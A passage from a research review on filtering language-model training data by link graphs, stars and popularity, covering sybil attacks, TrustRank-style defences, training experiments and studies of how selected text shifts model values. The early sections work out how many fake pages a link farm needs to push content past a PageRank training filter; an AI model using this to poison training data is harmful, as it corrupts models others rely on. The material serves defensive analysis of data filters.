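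In the proof, an attacker creates one fake for every node in the graph and reproduces every endorsement among the fakes. The fake copy of the most reputable node then gets the same score as the original, because a symmetric score depends only on the pattern of endorsements. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) uses this argument to explain why every search engine needs some trusted pages, since without them the graph gives no way to tell the real web from the copy.

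Cheating ordinary PageRank takes far fewer fakes. Suppose a page links to 100 fake pages, each fake links only back to it, and no links connect the group to the rest of the web. Let p be the page's score, f the score of each fake, and N the number of pages in the graph. With damping at 0.85 and restarts spread evenly,

p = 0.15/N + 0.85 · 100f

f = 0.15/N + 0.85 · p/100.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

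p = (0.15/N) · (1 + 85) / (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 46.5/N.

The average page scores 1/N, so this page scores about 46 times the average even though no honest site links to it. With no incoming links, it would have scored 0.15 times the average. Each additional fake page adds about 0.46 times the average, as long as the farm stays small compared with the web.

The farm of 101 pages has a total score of 101/N, exactly its share of the pages. The attacker gains because every new page adds a share of the restarts, and the links then concentrate nearly half of the farm's total score on one page. In the two-group example, with its assumed spread of scores, a filter that keeps the top 10% has its cut-off at about 2.2 times the average, and four fakes are enough to lift a page over it. An attacker who wants to get many pages into the training data can have some fakes link to the others, which link only among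 themselves. About 41% of the farm's pages can then pass the filter.

Farach-Colton and colleagues report that such attacks work in practice. To their knowledge, Google never used evenly spread restarts to rank search results, partly for this reason.

Some symmetric scores can still be harder to fool than others under the theorem. With harmonic centrality, a hundred fakes that link to a site add only 100 to its score. A single link from a well-connected site can add far more, because it puts millions of domains within three or four clicks. That may be why Common Crawl's engineers find harmonic centrality harder to spam. Copying the whole graph would still work, but the attacker would need tens of millions of domains.

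Scores computed from a trusted node can be sybilproof. One example is *maximum flow*, in which each endorsement is like a pipe of limited width, and an account's score is how much water could flow to it from the trusted node. Water can reach the attacker's fakes only through the pipes from honest people to the attacker. More fakes only add pipes behind that bottleneck, so no fake can score higher than the attacker would have scored alone.

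However, every fake can score as high as the attacker, because the calculation treats each account separately. If the attacker passes a cut-off, any number of fakes can pass too. A training filter therefore also needs to limit what all the fakes can obtain together, which sybilproofness in this sense does not do. Prost cites a flow-based score with such a limit, built for Advogato, a site for free-software developers. Seeded PageRank also has one.

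### What seeds guarantee

Suppose that no restarts land among the fakes. A random surfer can then reach them only through *attack edges*, the endorsements that honest nodes give to fakes. Let F be the flow across these edges: for each one, take the score of the honest page and divide it by the number of links on that page. Let T be the total score of all the fakes. At each step, the surfer is among the fakes only after following a link from another fake or crossing an attack edge, so

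T ≤ 0.85T + 0.85F,

which means that

T ≤ 0.85F / 0.15 ≈ 5.7F.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of fake accounts. These accounts can trap the surfer by linking only to each other, but a restart takes the surfer out after about seven steps on average.

Suppose an honest page with an average score has 20 links, one of which goes to a fake. However many fakes are behind that link, together they get at most 28% of an average page's score. If the cut-off is again 2.2 times the average, the attacker needs at least eight such links for each fake page that passes. Links from more prominent pages are worth more, so the attacker gains more by buying or hacking those. The bound makes fraud more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

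Seeded PageRank also isn't sybilproof in Cheng and Friedman's strict sense. A page with some incoming trust can raise its own score by up to 3.6 times by sending that trust to fakes that return it. According to Prost's comparison of earlier systems, EigenTrust, the seeded score for file-sharing networks, isn't sybilproof either, though its trusted members limit the damage.

The derivation also applies to honest accounts. Suppose a community of 1,000 honest sites, perhaps writing in a minority language or about an obscure craft, contains no seed and gets ten links from outside, each from a different average page with 20 links. The whole community then gets at most 2.8 times the score of one average page, so at most one of its sites can clear the cut-off. For its sites to reach the average score, the community would need about 3,500 such links, or 3.5 per site. The quality of the writing helps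 only if it attracts links from outside.

Honest communities usually get less than the bound allows, because they also link to outsiders and lose some trust with each link. In the two-group example with every seed in group A, group B's share of the score would rise from 8.0% to 22.1% if it stopped endorsing A. A ring of fake accounts has no reason to endorse outsiders, so it can avoid this loss.

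Farach-Colton and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between *spam resistance*, roughly what a spammer must spend for each unit of score, and *distortion*, how far the defence moves the ranking from what the links alone would give. A score that gave everything to a few trusted pages and nothing to the rest would be impossible to spam but useless as a ranking. Their preferred method, Min-PPR, computes a separate score from each of several trusted pages, keeps each page's lowest score and rescales the results. They prove that it combines high spam resistance with low distortion if the graph is *fast-mixing*, which means that the position of a random walk soon stops depending on where it began. They also prove that no version of PageRank has low distortion on a graph that is not fast-mixing.

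### Sybil defences as community detection

Mohaisen and Kim explain that social network defences such as SybilGuard and SybilRank need the honest region to be fast-mixing, which means that where a short random walk ends hardly depends on where it began. A walk of 10 to 15 steps is supposed to be enough in a network of a million people. This condition fails if a large honest group has only a few ties to the rest. The defences also assume few attack edges, which are ties between fake and honest accounts, because an attacker can create accounts freely but can't easily persuade strangers to befriend them.

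In SybilGuard, every account sends a random walk through the friendship graph, and one account accepts another if their walks cross. In a well-connected honest region, two sufficiently long walks almost always cross. A walk from a fake account has to pass through one of the few attack edges before it can meet many walks from honest accounts.

SybilRank is designed for the operator of a network, who can see the whole graph. It places all the trust on chosen seed accounts, then repeatedly splits each account's trust equally among its friends. After a few rounds it stops, divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and ranks the accounts by the result. Stopping early matters because friendships are mutual. If the process continued indefinitely, each account's trust would become proportional to its number of friends, and after the division fakes would score the same as everyone else.

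Suppose one in a thousand of the honest accounts' friendships leads to a fake. Once trust has spread through the honest region, about 0.1% of it passes to the fakes each round, or just over 1% in twelve rounds. By then the honest accounts have nearly equal scores, and the fakes have little trust to divide among themselves. An honest group connected to the rest by equally few friendships will also have received little trust.

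Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, showed that this problem is common to such defences. They compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilInfer and SumUp by converting each one's verdicts into a ranking of accounts. On an artificial network of two honest communities with 256 members each, the four rankings agreed closely on the top 256 accounts, which were essentially the members of the trusted account's own community, but agreed little on the order within either community.

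The defences were therefore detecting communities. Viswanath and colleagues confirmed this by using an ordinary community-detection algorithm to look for fakes. It performed about as well as the purpose-built defences.

They then tested what happens as honest people divide into clearer groups. Starting with 512 honest accounts and about 3,900 links, they rewired the network step by step until only five links joined its two halves. At each stage they attached 256 fakes with 40 links and measured how often a defence ranked a random fake below a random honest account. When the division was strongest, all four defences did little better than guessing. The fakes then had more links to honest accounts than the two honest halves had to each other, so a method that used only the graph had little chance of telling fake accounts from honest ones.

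The same trend held across eight real networks, including friendships, emails and co-authorships. The defences tended to be less accurate where community structure was stronger (correlation −0.81). The fakes were simulated, and the largest network had fewer than 15,000 accounts. But the tests do show that the defences fail on realistic patterns of honest ties, which matters more here than the exact accuracy.

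Researchers disagree about how often the fast-mixing condition holds. Farach-Colton and colleagues consider it established for real social networks, while Viswanath and colleagues cite measurements suggesting that many of these networks mix more slowly than people had thought. The condition seems less likely to hold for the web, where links run one way. In the crawl that Wu and colleagues studied, even an endless walk from the seeds would have missed most pages.

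### Ways to let honest outsiders in

The most direct remedy is to place seeds in more communities. But the people who choose seeds must know that a community exists and be able to tell its honest members from impostors. If they choose a fraudster as a seed by mistake, they supply the fraud with trust.

Prost's design for a scientific publishing network, MagMell, tries to reduce both risks. It uses five separate sets of seeds, drawn by lottery across research communities and types of institution, and replaces a fifth of each set every year. A fifth of the places go to members drawn at random regardless of reputation, so that established groups don't fill them all. Each account's trust is the median of its scores from the five sets, so an attacker who captures two sets can't raise it above the highest score from the other three. But if an isolated field can be reached only from its own seeds,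 and it has seeds in just two of the five sets, its median score is zero.

*Proof of personhood* checks identities instead of the graph. It verifies that each account belongs to a different living person, but not necessarily who that person is. One proposal is the "pseudonym party", where people gather in person to get credentials. Gatherings held at the same time come close to meeting two of Douceur's conditions, since each person has only one body and can't be in two places at once.

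With such a check, a filter could safely spread PageRank's restarts over all verified people. This would give every community the guaranteed minimum that group B had with even restarts. But group B still fell short of its share of the authors, and proof of personhood doesn't reduce the homophily that caused this. It also doesn't stop real people from selling endorsements, and it can't be applied to the people who wrote the old web pages in an archive. People who can't attend a gathering, or who would be in danger if they did, would be left out.

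Attackers can also choose where to connect. Viswanath and colleagues found that fakes do much more damage if they aim their few links at accounts close to the trusted one. Schoenebeck and colleagues, whose work Prost summarises, showed that fakes can also defeat these defences from the edge of the network. Honest accounts there have few ties to the centre and look much like fakes, so an attacker who befriends some of them can hide among them. Changing the cut-off would either remove both groups or admit both. Schoenebeck and colleagues proposed using other structure in the network instead of the sparse boundary around the fakes.

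Another approach is to drop the single ranking for everyone. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes a protocol that lets honest users deal reliably with one another. Its guarantee covers every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can coexist. But the protocol is designed for users who repeatedly decide whether to interact with each other, not for building a shared dataset.

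MagMell keeps a common ranking but gives the seeded score a smaller part in it. It compares each account's trust with that of others in the same research community and penalises only accounts in the lowest 2%, so an insular field doesn't lose out merely for being far from the seeds. This works only if most accounts in a community are genuine, because a large enough group of fakes would determine what counts as normal. MagMell therefore also restricts entry. A member who vouches for a newcomer risks some reputation and can vouch for only about five people a year. Newcomers without a voucher can gain entry through recognition from at least two communities over six months.

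An account's final rank in MagMell depends on its weakest signal, so fakes that improve one signal gain nothing if they damage another. In Prost's simulations, 400 fake endorsements lowered a newcomer's paper-based ranking by 62 percentage points under this rule, but raised it by 42 points under a simple average of the signals. The rule also ranked honest researchers less accurately, with a correlation to their true quality of 0.51, compared with 0.62 for the average. The system sent 9.5% of honest accounts with unusual habits, such as writing mainly for their own field, to a human examiner, compared with 3.5% of other honest accounts. These figures come from invented populations, and nobody has yet built MagMell.

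## Training experiments: does filtering by links or stars make a more capable model?

A reputation filter that drops honest newcomers and small communities might still be worth using if it produced better models. Five research groups have tested this by training models that differ only in their data. In all five experiments, a model trained on the best-connected pages or the most popular code did worse than one trained on a random sample or on the unfiltered pool. Most of the differences are small, and the groups usually trained only one model per condition, so the overall direction is more certain than the individual results.

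### PageRank as a filter on web text

In the simplest test, from the DCLM data-selection contest, Li and colleagues sorted a pool of cleaned web pages into fifths by the PageRank score of each page's host in Common Crawl's host graph. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens from each fifth. On DCLM's core tasks, where guessing scores 0, the model trained on the top fifth scored 26.1, while a model trained on the pool without this filter scored 27.5. A model trained on data selected by the best text classifier, which had learned partly from upvoted Reddit answers, scored 30.2.

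The other four fifths, from higher to lower PageRank, scored 27.3, 26.6, 26.3 and 27.1. There is no trend, and the least-linked fifth beat the most-linked one by a point. More surprisingly, a random sample from all five fifths scored 27.8, higher than any single fifth. If PageRank simply separated useful pages from useless ones, some fifths should have beaten the sample.

One explanation is that each fifth is too uniform, and a model learns more from the full mix. Another is that the random sample scored high by chance. Li and colleagues say they could not explore enough how much scores vary between runs, but their two nearly identical baselines scored 27.5 and 27.8, which gives a rough idea. Chance in one run is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since all five fifths also scored below 27.5.

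### Crawling towards links or towards useful text

Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Craw4LLM*, tested links at an earlier stage, when a crawler decides which pages to fetch. They simulated three crawlers on 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index. Each crawler started from 10,000 random addresses and repeatedly fetched the top 10,000 pages in its queue until it had 20 million. The first crawler ranked pages by their number of incoming links, the second ordered them randomly, and the third ranked them by their score from DCLM's text classifier.

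Yu and colleagues trained a 411-million-parameter model on each crawler's pages and a comparison model on 20 million pages drawn from the top-rated tenth of the whole collection. The link-following crawler's model reached 69.5% of the comparison model's score, the random crawler's 78.1%, and the classifier-guided crawler's 95.3%.

Filtering the text after crawling recovered some of the lost performance. When the first two crawlers fetched twice as many pages and the classifier kept the better half, their models reached 83.3% and 87.7%. Yu and colleagues estimate that the link-following crawler would need to fetch 4.8 times as many pages to match the classifier-guided one. They used incoming links as a stand-in for PageRank because the two are closely correlated. Their link-following crawler also knew every page's full link count in advance, an advantage no real crawler has.

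Ostendorff suggests that language may partly explain why links did poorly in such studies. Classifiers trained on English text can behave oddly on other languages. DCLM's classifier gave the median non-English host a score of 0.29 and the median English host 0.0005. Centrality also varies with language, so pooling all languages can hide a relationship between centrality and classifier scores. In Ostendorff's data, the correlation between harmonic centrality and the DCLM score was −0.08 across all hosts but +0.06 among English ones, which would still be of little use for filtering. Language can't explain Yu and colleagues' result, though, because their crawlers visited only English pages.

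A crawler can judge a host's quality much better from a few of its pages than from its centrality in the link graph. Ostendorff found that the quality of three pages from a host correlated at 0.53 with the quality of its other pages. In simulations, a crawler that sampled three pages per host and then fetched the best-scoring hosts in full collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as one that crawled every host to the same depth. Crawling central hosts more deeply was barely better than crawling all hosts equally. Ostendorff measured quality with classifier scores and did not train any language models.

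In Yu and colleagues' simulated crawls, pages with high classifier scores tended to link to other high-scoring pages, and the pattern held two clicks away. TrustRank relies on a similar tendency. Which pages link to a page may therefore be more informative than how many do. None of the five experiments tested a seeded score, so they don't show whether a filter like TrustRank would do better than PageRank.

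### Central and peripheral hosts

*Hubs or Fringes* tried two other kinds of centrality on its graph of 13.9 million hosts. *Betweenness centrality* measures how often a host lies on the shortest route between others:

B(v) = Σ σ(s,t | v) / σ(s,t).

The sum runs over all pairs of other hosts s and t. σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths of links from s to t, and σ(s,t | v) is the number of those that pass through v. Suppose a site is the only bridge between two clusters of ten sites each, with links running both ways. It lies on every path between the clusters, so it gets one point for each of the 200 ordered pairs, even if few sites link to it directly.

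*Katz centrality* rewards links from hosts that themselves score highly:

K(v) = η · Σ K(w) + τ.

The sum runs over every host w that links to v, τ is a base score that every host receives, and η is a constant small enough for the scores to converge. PageRank divides a host's score among its links. Katz centrality passes the same amount along each link however many there are, so a directory with a million links can raise the scores of a million hosts without diluting the boost to each.

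Computing both measures for the whole graph took under nine hours. A host's centrality can differ greatly from how respected it is. Facebook, Google and YouTube have the highest betweenness, but toptohigh.com and articlement.com, whose sample pages read like promotional articles, both rank above the English Wikipedia. The ten lowest-ranked hosts include a Swedish producer of dance films and a personal site of creative writing.

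Badoni, Chen and Wang built their training sets from a cleaned part of the DCLM pool and followed DCLM's training recipe. The table shows the results for models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on about 28 billion tokens. The scores are percentages of correct answers with no correction for guessing, so they are not comparable with DCLM's. The experiments use *eigenvector centrality* in place of PageRank, a closely related measure that takes more computation.

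| Training data | Common sense | Comprehension | Knowledge | Reasoning | Language | All 23 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 57.3 | 37.9 | 34.2 | 19.0 | 39.9 | 39.8 |
| Highest PageRank stand-in | 56.9 | 37.4 | 34.8 | 19.3 | 38.1 | 39.6 |
| Highest betweenness | 56.7 | 37.1 | 33.9 | 19.9 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| Lowest betweenness | 57.4 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 19.8 | 39.5 | 40.0 |
| Highest Katz | 56.1 | 35.5 | 34.4 | 20.4 | 39.1 | 39.2 |
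| Lowest Katz | 57.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 | 20.2 | 40.2 | 40.5 |
| Half highest, half lowest betweenness | 59.5 | 39.4 | 35.4 | 21.4 | 40.2 | 41.4 |
| DCLM text classifier | 59.8 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 20.7 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| The half-and-half mix with the classifier | 60.8 | 42.6 | 39.7 | 22.6 | 41.9 | 43.8 |

All three methods of keeping well-connected hosts, as a reputation filter would, scored slightly below random sampling. Keeping the least-connected hosts scored slightly above it.

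Peripheral hosts seem to help most with knowledge, adding 1.2 points when chosen by betweenness and 1.1 when chosen by Katz centrality. The paper suggests that they hold specialised facts that large sites lack. But almost half of the betweenness gain came from a law-school test of logic puzzles, which the paper counts as a knowledge task, while the score on *Jeopardy!* trivia fell. The Katz result is better evidence for this explanation, because the logic score fell and all five other knowledge tasks improved.

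Choosing the hosts with the highest Katz centrality lowered comprehension by 2.4 points, the largest loss in any category, and scores fell on all four comprehension tasks. The same model gained 1.4 points on reasoning, but that category has only four tasks, and one of them has just 32 questions, so a single answer changes its score by about three points. Every selection in the table improved reasoning, including those of peripheral hosts, so the gain is weak evidence that central hosts in particular help.

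#### How solid is the gain from mixing?

The equal mix of central and peripheral hosts beat random sampling by 1.6 points and scored higher on 19 of the 23 tasks. More than half of the gain came from CommonsenseQA, the law-school logic test and a bracket-matching puzzle. CommonsenseQA has five answer choices per question, so guessing scores about 20%. Models trained on the six mixtures tested scored from 20% to 34% on it, which suggests that small models' results on this task are unstable.

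The winning mixture also failed in a smaller model with 412 million parameters, where it scored 31.5, a point below random sampling. *Hubs or Fringes* reports that the gain from mixing grows with model size, from 0.1 to 1.6 points, but this compares the best mixture at each size, and those were different recipes. Larger models may make better use of the winning mixture. The reversal could also be partly chance, because when Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data, scores at 412 million parameters predicted scores at 6.9 billion well, with a correlation of 0.89.

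Adding the text classifier to the mix raised the score to 43.8. For the central half of the data, the researchers multiplied each page's centrality by its classifier score and kept the pages with the highest results. For the peripheral half, they divided centrality by the classifier score and kept the pages with the lowest results, which favours good pages on obscure hosts. All 18 combinations of centrality and classifier scores they tried at this size beat the classifier alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

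This is more convincing than a single best result picked from many attempts. However, all 18 comparisons use the same classifier-only model, which did little better than guessing on CommonsenseQA and on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test. Those two tasks account for nearly two-thirds of the best combination's gain.

#### A loss that recurs across studies

Four tasks provide stronger evidence that central hosts make worse training data for some skills. Each has thousands of questions, so luck on individual questions matters less. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and in LAMBADA it predicts the last word of a passage. In SQuAD and CoQA, it answers questions about a text. The next table shows how many percentage points each link-based selection gained or lost on these tasks compared with random selection in the same study.

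| Selection | Model size | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | SQuAD | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest betweenness, *Hubs or Fringes* | 1.4 billion | −1.6 | −1.5 | −3.1 | −1.1 |
| Highest Katz, *Hubs or Fringes* | 1.4 billion | −2.7 | −1.9 | −3.9 | −2.0 |
| PageRank stand-in, *Hubs or Fringes* | 1.4 billion | −3.2 | −3.8 | −3.2 | −1.8 |
| Highest betweenness, *Hubs or Fringes* | 412 million | −2.2 | −3.0 | −5.0 | −0.4 |
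| Highest Katz, *Hubs or Fringes* | 412 million | −2.4 | −2.7 | −6.0 | −0.7 |
| Most incoming links, Yu and colleagues | 411 million | −1.9 | −3.9 | −2.7 | −1.3 |

All 24 differences are negative. The two studies used different web graphs and different collections of pages, so their agreement is hard to attribute to chance. The pattern doesn't extend to every large task, because on completing facts from the database Wikidata, some of these selections raised scores and others lowered them.

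The sample pages in *Hubs or Fringes* suggest a reason. The text from Google's host is a stock quote, LinkedIn's is a list of jobs and recommendations, and YouTube's is mostly notices about unavailable features. Such pages attract links because people use the services behind them, but they contain little of the connected prose that helps a model on these four tasks.

### GitHub stars

On GitHub, where programmers publish their projects, users can star a project, or *repository*, that they like. Some earlier code datasets used stars as a sign of quality. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *SantaCoder* by training models of 1.1 billion parameters, each on 118 billion tokens of Python, Java and JavaScript.

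The baseline dataset held 268 gigabytes of code. Keeping only files from repositories with at least 5 stars, a low cut-off, removed 69% of it and left 83 gigabytes. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars.

The researchers asked each model to write short functions from descriptions and ran hidden tests on the results. They measured *pass@100*, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes the tests. The star filter lowered it by 3 to 6 points in all three languages, on two sets of problems. It also lowered the models' accuracy at restoring a missing line of code exactly, from 64% to 54% in Java, from 61% to 57% in JavaScript and from 42% to 37% in Python. Two other filters, one removing more near-duplicates and the other removing files with too few or too many comments, mostly brought small gains in writing functions. Each removed about a fifth of the data, much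 less than the star filter did.

The amount of data is a confound. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one trained on star-filtered data went through its smaller dataset about 3.2 times as often, and a model learns less from repeated text. Ben Allal and colleagues report that the two models' scores diverged early in training, and conclude that the quality of the filtered data also hurt performance.

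The reply makes repetition an unlikely cause, since neither model could have repeated much data by then. But it doesn't show whether the cause was poor quality or lack of variety. Training a model on a random 83 gigabytes of the original code would have helped answer this. If that model had matched the baseline, the cause would be the choice of popular projects, and if it had matched the star-filtered model, the size of the dataset would be enough to explain the worse performance.

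*OpenCoder* (2024) repeated the experiment with two models of 1.5 billion parameters and the same cut-off of 5 stars. Again the model trained on the original code did better, but the model trained on the filtered code had a lower *training loss*, meaning it predicted its own training text more accurately. *OpenCoder* interprets this as a sign that starred code is higher in quality but less varied, and a map of the two datasets showed that the filter had changed the overall distribution of code. However, a lower loss is weak evidence of quality because uniform text is easier to predict regardless of its quality. The replication also lacked a random sample of equal size for comparison.

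Developers still use stars for narrower purposes. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) describes a collection of 1.1 trillion tokens of code with a high-quality subset of 182 billion tokens. The filter used to select that subset combined star and fork counts (a fork is a user's own copy of a repository) with checks on the code itself and a classifier trained on a language model's ratings.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) took discussions, proposed changes and edit histories only from repositories with more than 10 stars. Stars may suit this kind of data better than ordinary code files, since a project without users has few discussions to learn from. The model's developers filtered ordinary code files with rules about the code. They found that keeping only files with no violations removed too much, and got the best results by accepting up to six violations per file.

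*Seed-Coder* (2025) scored each GitHub file with a model that reads the file itself, and dropped only about the worst tenth. The scoring model was trained on ratings from a larger language model. This kind of filter doesn't depend on star counts, which people can buy, and it can keep a good program that nobody has starred.

### How far the results reach

The largest model in these five experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models have. Li and colleagues found that scores at 1.4 billion parameters predicted scores at 6.9 billion with a correlation of 0.92, so the ranking of filters probably holds up to at least that size. There is no direct evidence for larger models. Repeated runs would also help, since Yu and colleagues had the resources to train each model only once, and *Hubs or Fringes* reports a single score for each recipe.

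The pools were also fairly clean to begin with. Li and colleagues removed spam and duplicates before applying any centrality score, as did *Hubs or Fringes*, and Yu and colleagues used pages already selected for a search engine's index. TrustRank succeeded at pushing spam down the rankings, but these pools had little spam left. Filtering by links might help more on a raw crawl, though a developer would have to compare it with the text rules that already remove spam with little compute.

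All five experiments scored pages, sites or repositories rather than people. Ostendorff found that differences between hosts account for only about half of the variation in classifier scores, so even a perfect host score would miss the differences among pages on the same host. A filter based on who follows or vouches for each author could capture some of those differences. It could also favour authors with large followings over better writers, and these experiments provide no evidence for either effect.

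None of the researchers tested their models' opinions or conduct. *Hubs or Fringes* warns that central hosts tend to be large, mostly English-language platforms, and that choosing by centrality could under-represent languages and regions whose sites have fewer links. It does not measure whether this happened in its own training data.

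## Training experiments: does selecting by popularity or community change a model's values?

Selecting text by popularity or community can change the opinions a small model expresses, sometimes slightly and sometimes a lot. But nobody appears to have published the most direct test of a reputation filter, which would be to train a model on text from authors chosen by a graph score and then measure its values. *Hubs or Fringes* chose web hosts by a graph score but tested only skills. The studies that measured opinions or conduct selected text in other ways, such as counting interactions with each post or sorting people into political camps.

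### Short popular tweets and long ignored ones

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a filter based on raw counts. The researchers asked whether language models suffer something like "brain rot", slang for the mental dulling that people blame on too much trivial online content. They took a million public posts from Twitter, now X, and counted each post's interactions (likes, retweets, replies and quotes). One training set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 interactions, and the comparison set contained posts of more than 100 tokens with no interactions. Each set had about 1.22 million tokens.

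The researchers trained four chat models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the text in each set, going through it three times. This kind of training damages a model's ability to follow instructions, so they then trained every model on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. They also trained the original models on the same examples to keep the comparison fair.

Meta's Llama 3 8B changed the most. When prompted to reason step by step, the original model scored 77.2% on hard school science questions. It scored 72.1% after training on the long, ignored posts and 57.2% after training on the short, popular ones, mostly because it often answered without reasoning first. On a personality test, its psychopathy score was 2.2 originally, 39.7 after the ignored posts and 75.7 after the popular ones.

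The next table gives the results for all four models. The last four columns show the score after training on popular posts minus the score after training on ignored posts. Compliance risk is another model's rating of how far the tested model went along with harmful requests, on a scale up to 100.

| Model | Psychopathy, original | Psychopathy, ignored posts | Psychopathy, popular posts | Narcissism | Machiavellianism | Agreeableness | Compliance risk |
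|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | +25.1 | +9.3 | −11.0 | +20.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.9 | −2.3 | −2.7 | +1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | +10.1 | −2.3 | −2.3 | +16.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | +7.9 | +8.1 | −2.6 | +7.4 |

All four models scored higher on psychopathy and compliance, and lower on agreeableness, after training on popular posts than after training on ignored ones. This is some evidence of a real effect, but its size is very uncertain. In the three Qwen models, the psychopathy gap averages only about 3 points, and narcissism and Machiavellianism rose in some models and fell in others.

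### How much of the change is due to popularity

A reputation filter would select for popularity, but these two sets of posts also differ in length. Xing and colleagues separated the two factors by training Llama 3 8B on pairs of sets that differed only in popularity or only in length. The table shows how many points the model's scores changed when it trained on popular posts, short posts, or posts that were both.

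| What differed between the sets | Science questions | Finding information in long texts | Compliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Length | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Popularity hurt reasoning more than shortness did, but shortness had a much larger effect on compliance with harmful requests. Popularity's effect on compliance was 6.4 points, which could be noise, since in the main experiment the compliance risk of Qwen 2.5 7B was 61.0 when 80% of its training posts were short and popular, but only 44.4 when all of them were. Xing and colleagues did not run the personality test here, so we don't know how popularity alone affects the psychopathy score, their most striking result.

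Both of the original sets are also extreme. Only 2.8% of the posts had more than 500 interactions, and only 1.3% were longer than 100 tokens. A developer considering a filter would want to compare the selected posts with unfiltered ones. Xing and colleagues did this by training Llama 3 8B on a random sample of posts. Its compliance risk was 83.1 after the random posts and 88.8 after the short popular ones, a gap of 5.7 points, compared with 20.8 between the short popular posts and the long ignored ones. The gap in reasoning shrinks from 14.9 points to 9.6.

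Most of the rise in compliance therefore came from training on ordinary tweets of any kind. Training on an equal amount of general web text also raised the risk, from 61.4 to 75.2, which suggests that further training on any text weakens a chat model's safeguards. The researchers did not report personality scores for either comparison.

Popularity could still affect values through the tone of the posts it selects. In samples of 5,000 posts from each set, the short popular posts scored higher for anger, insults and toxicity, and about three times as high for negative sentiment. They also used words such as "I" and "me" about four times as often. Xing and colleagues consider these differences possible causes of the personality changes, but did not test them separately. The comparison posts were also unusual, since about a fifth were near-copies of other posts.

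A post's interaction count also differs from a score for its author. Xing and colleagues point out that a badly written post can become popular just because an influential account posted it. A filter that scored authors would keep everything such an account wrote, including the posts that nobody liked.

### How far to trust the personality scores

The personality test, TRAIT, has the model choose what to do in concrete situations. Xing and colleagues prefer this to a questionnaire in which the model describes itself, because the model can make up those answers. Its choices between written options still may not predict how it behaves in conversation.

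Low scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to character. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which used the same test, explains that each question has four options, two of which show the trait. A model that guessed would therefore score about 50 on every trait. If training on tweets made Llama worse at answering the questions, its psychopathy score would rise from 2.2 towards 50 even if its character had not changed. This may partly explain why the long, ignored posts raised the score to 39.7.

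Qwen 3 4B may show the reverse. The original model scored between 43 and 56 on five of the eight traits, close to the 50 that guessing would give. After training on either set of tweets, all five scores were much further from 50.

Guessing can't explain all of Llama's results, since its psychopathy score of 75.7 is well above 50 and its conscientiousness score stayed near 90 throughout. However, the scores were unstable. In another experiment, where Xing and colleagues had a language model sort the posts into junk and high-quality text by content, Llama's psychopathy score was 46.1 with all junk, 9.3 with 80% junk and 25.8 with none. Repeated runs would be needed to tell how much of the increase after training on popular posts was chance.

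The timing matters too. The 1.22 million tokens are a tiny amount of text, but the models received them after their original training, with no other text to dilute them. A filter for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, would affect far more text, and developers would tune the model's conduct afterwards. Xing and colleagues say they wanted to study updates to finished models, not training from scratch. The strength of the update also mattered, as the gap on long texts fell from 18.7 points to 4.3 when they made each adjustment to the model ten times smaller.

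### Training on one community's text

A reputation filter can also change values by changing which communities supply the text. In *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022), Twitter follows determined whose text a model learned from. The researchers checked which of 930 politicians each of about 1.07 million active US users followed. They counted people as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republicans, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democrats. They chose different thresholds so that the two groups' sizes would roughly match the parties' shares of Twitter users. The rule assigned about 255,000 people to a party, just under a quarter of the total.

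Jiang and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), one on 4.76 million tweets from Democrats and the other on 4.76 million from Republicans. For each of 30 public figures and groups, both models completed a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier rated how positive the completions were. In 97.3% of cases, averaged over five runs, the more positive model was the one trained on tweets from the party whose supporters had rated that figure or group higher in a national survey. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the most likely next word was "hero" for the Democratic model and "liar" for the Republican one.

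The models may have done this partly from memory, since about two-thirds of the tweets they produced with this kind of prompt were already in their training data. Simply rating the real tweets that mentioned each name or group gave the right answer 93.3% of the time, only about one item in 30 fewer than the models. The test also shows only which party's model was more positive, not how far apart the models' opinions were. Jiang and colleagues did not train the models further to see whether the differences would last.

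Their rule also differs from a reputation filter in using the endorsements that authors give rather than the ones they receive. The two are often correlated in a homophilic network, so the study supports the idea that choosing authors by their place in a follow graph can change a model's opinions. But the study left out everyone who followed politicians from both parties, which probably made the two groups more different than a reputation filter would.

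Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) measured the size of such changes in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. After removing text that a classifier flagged as hateful, they further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit forums. They then scored the models on the political compass test, which uses 62 statements to place respondents on an economic scale and a social scale, each running from −10 to 10.

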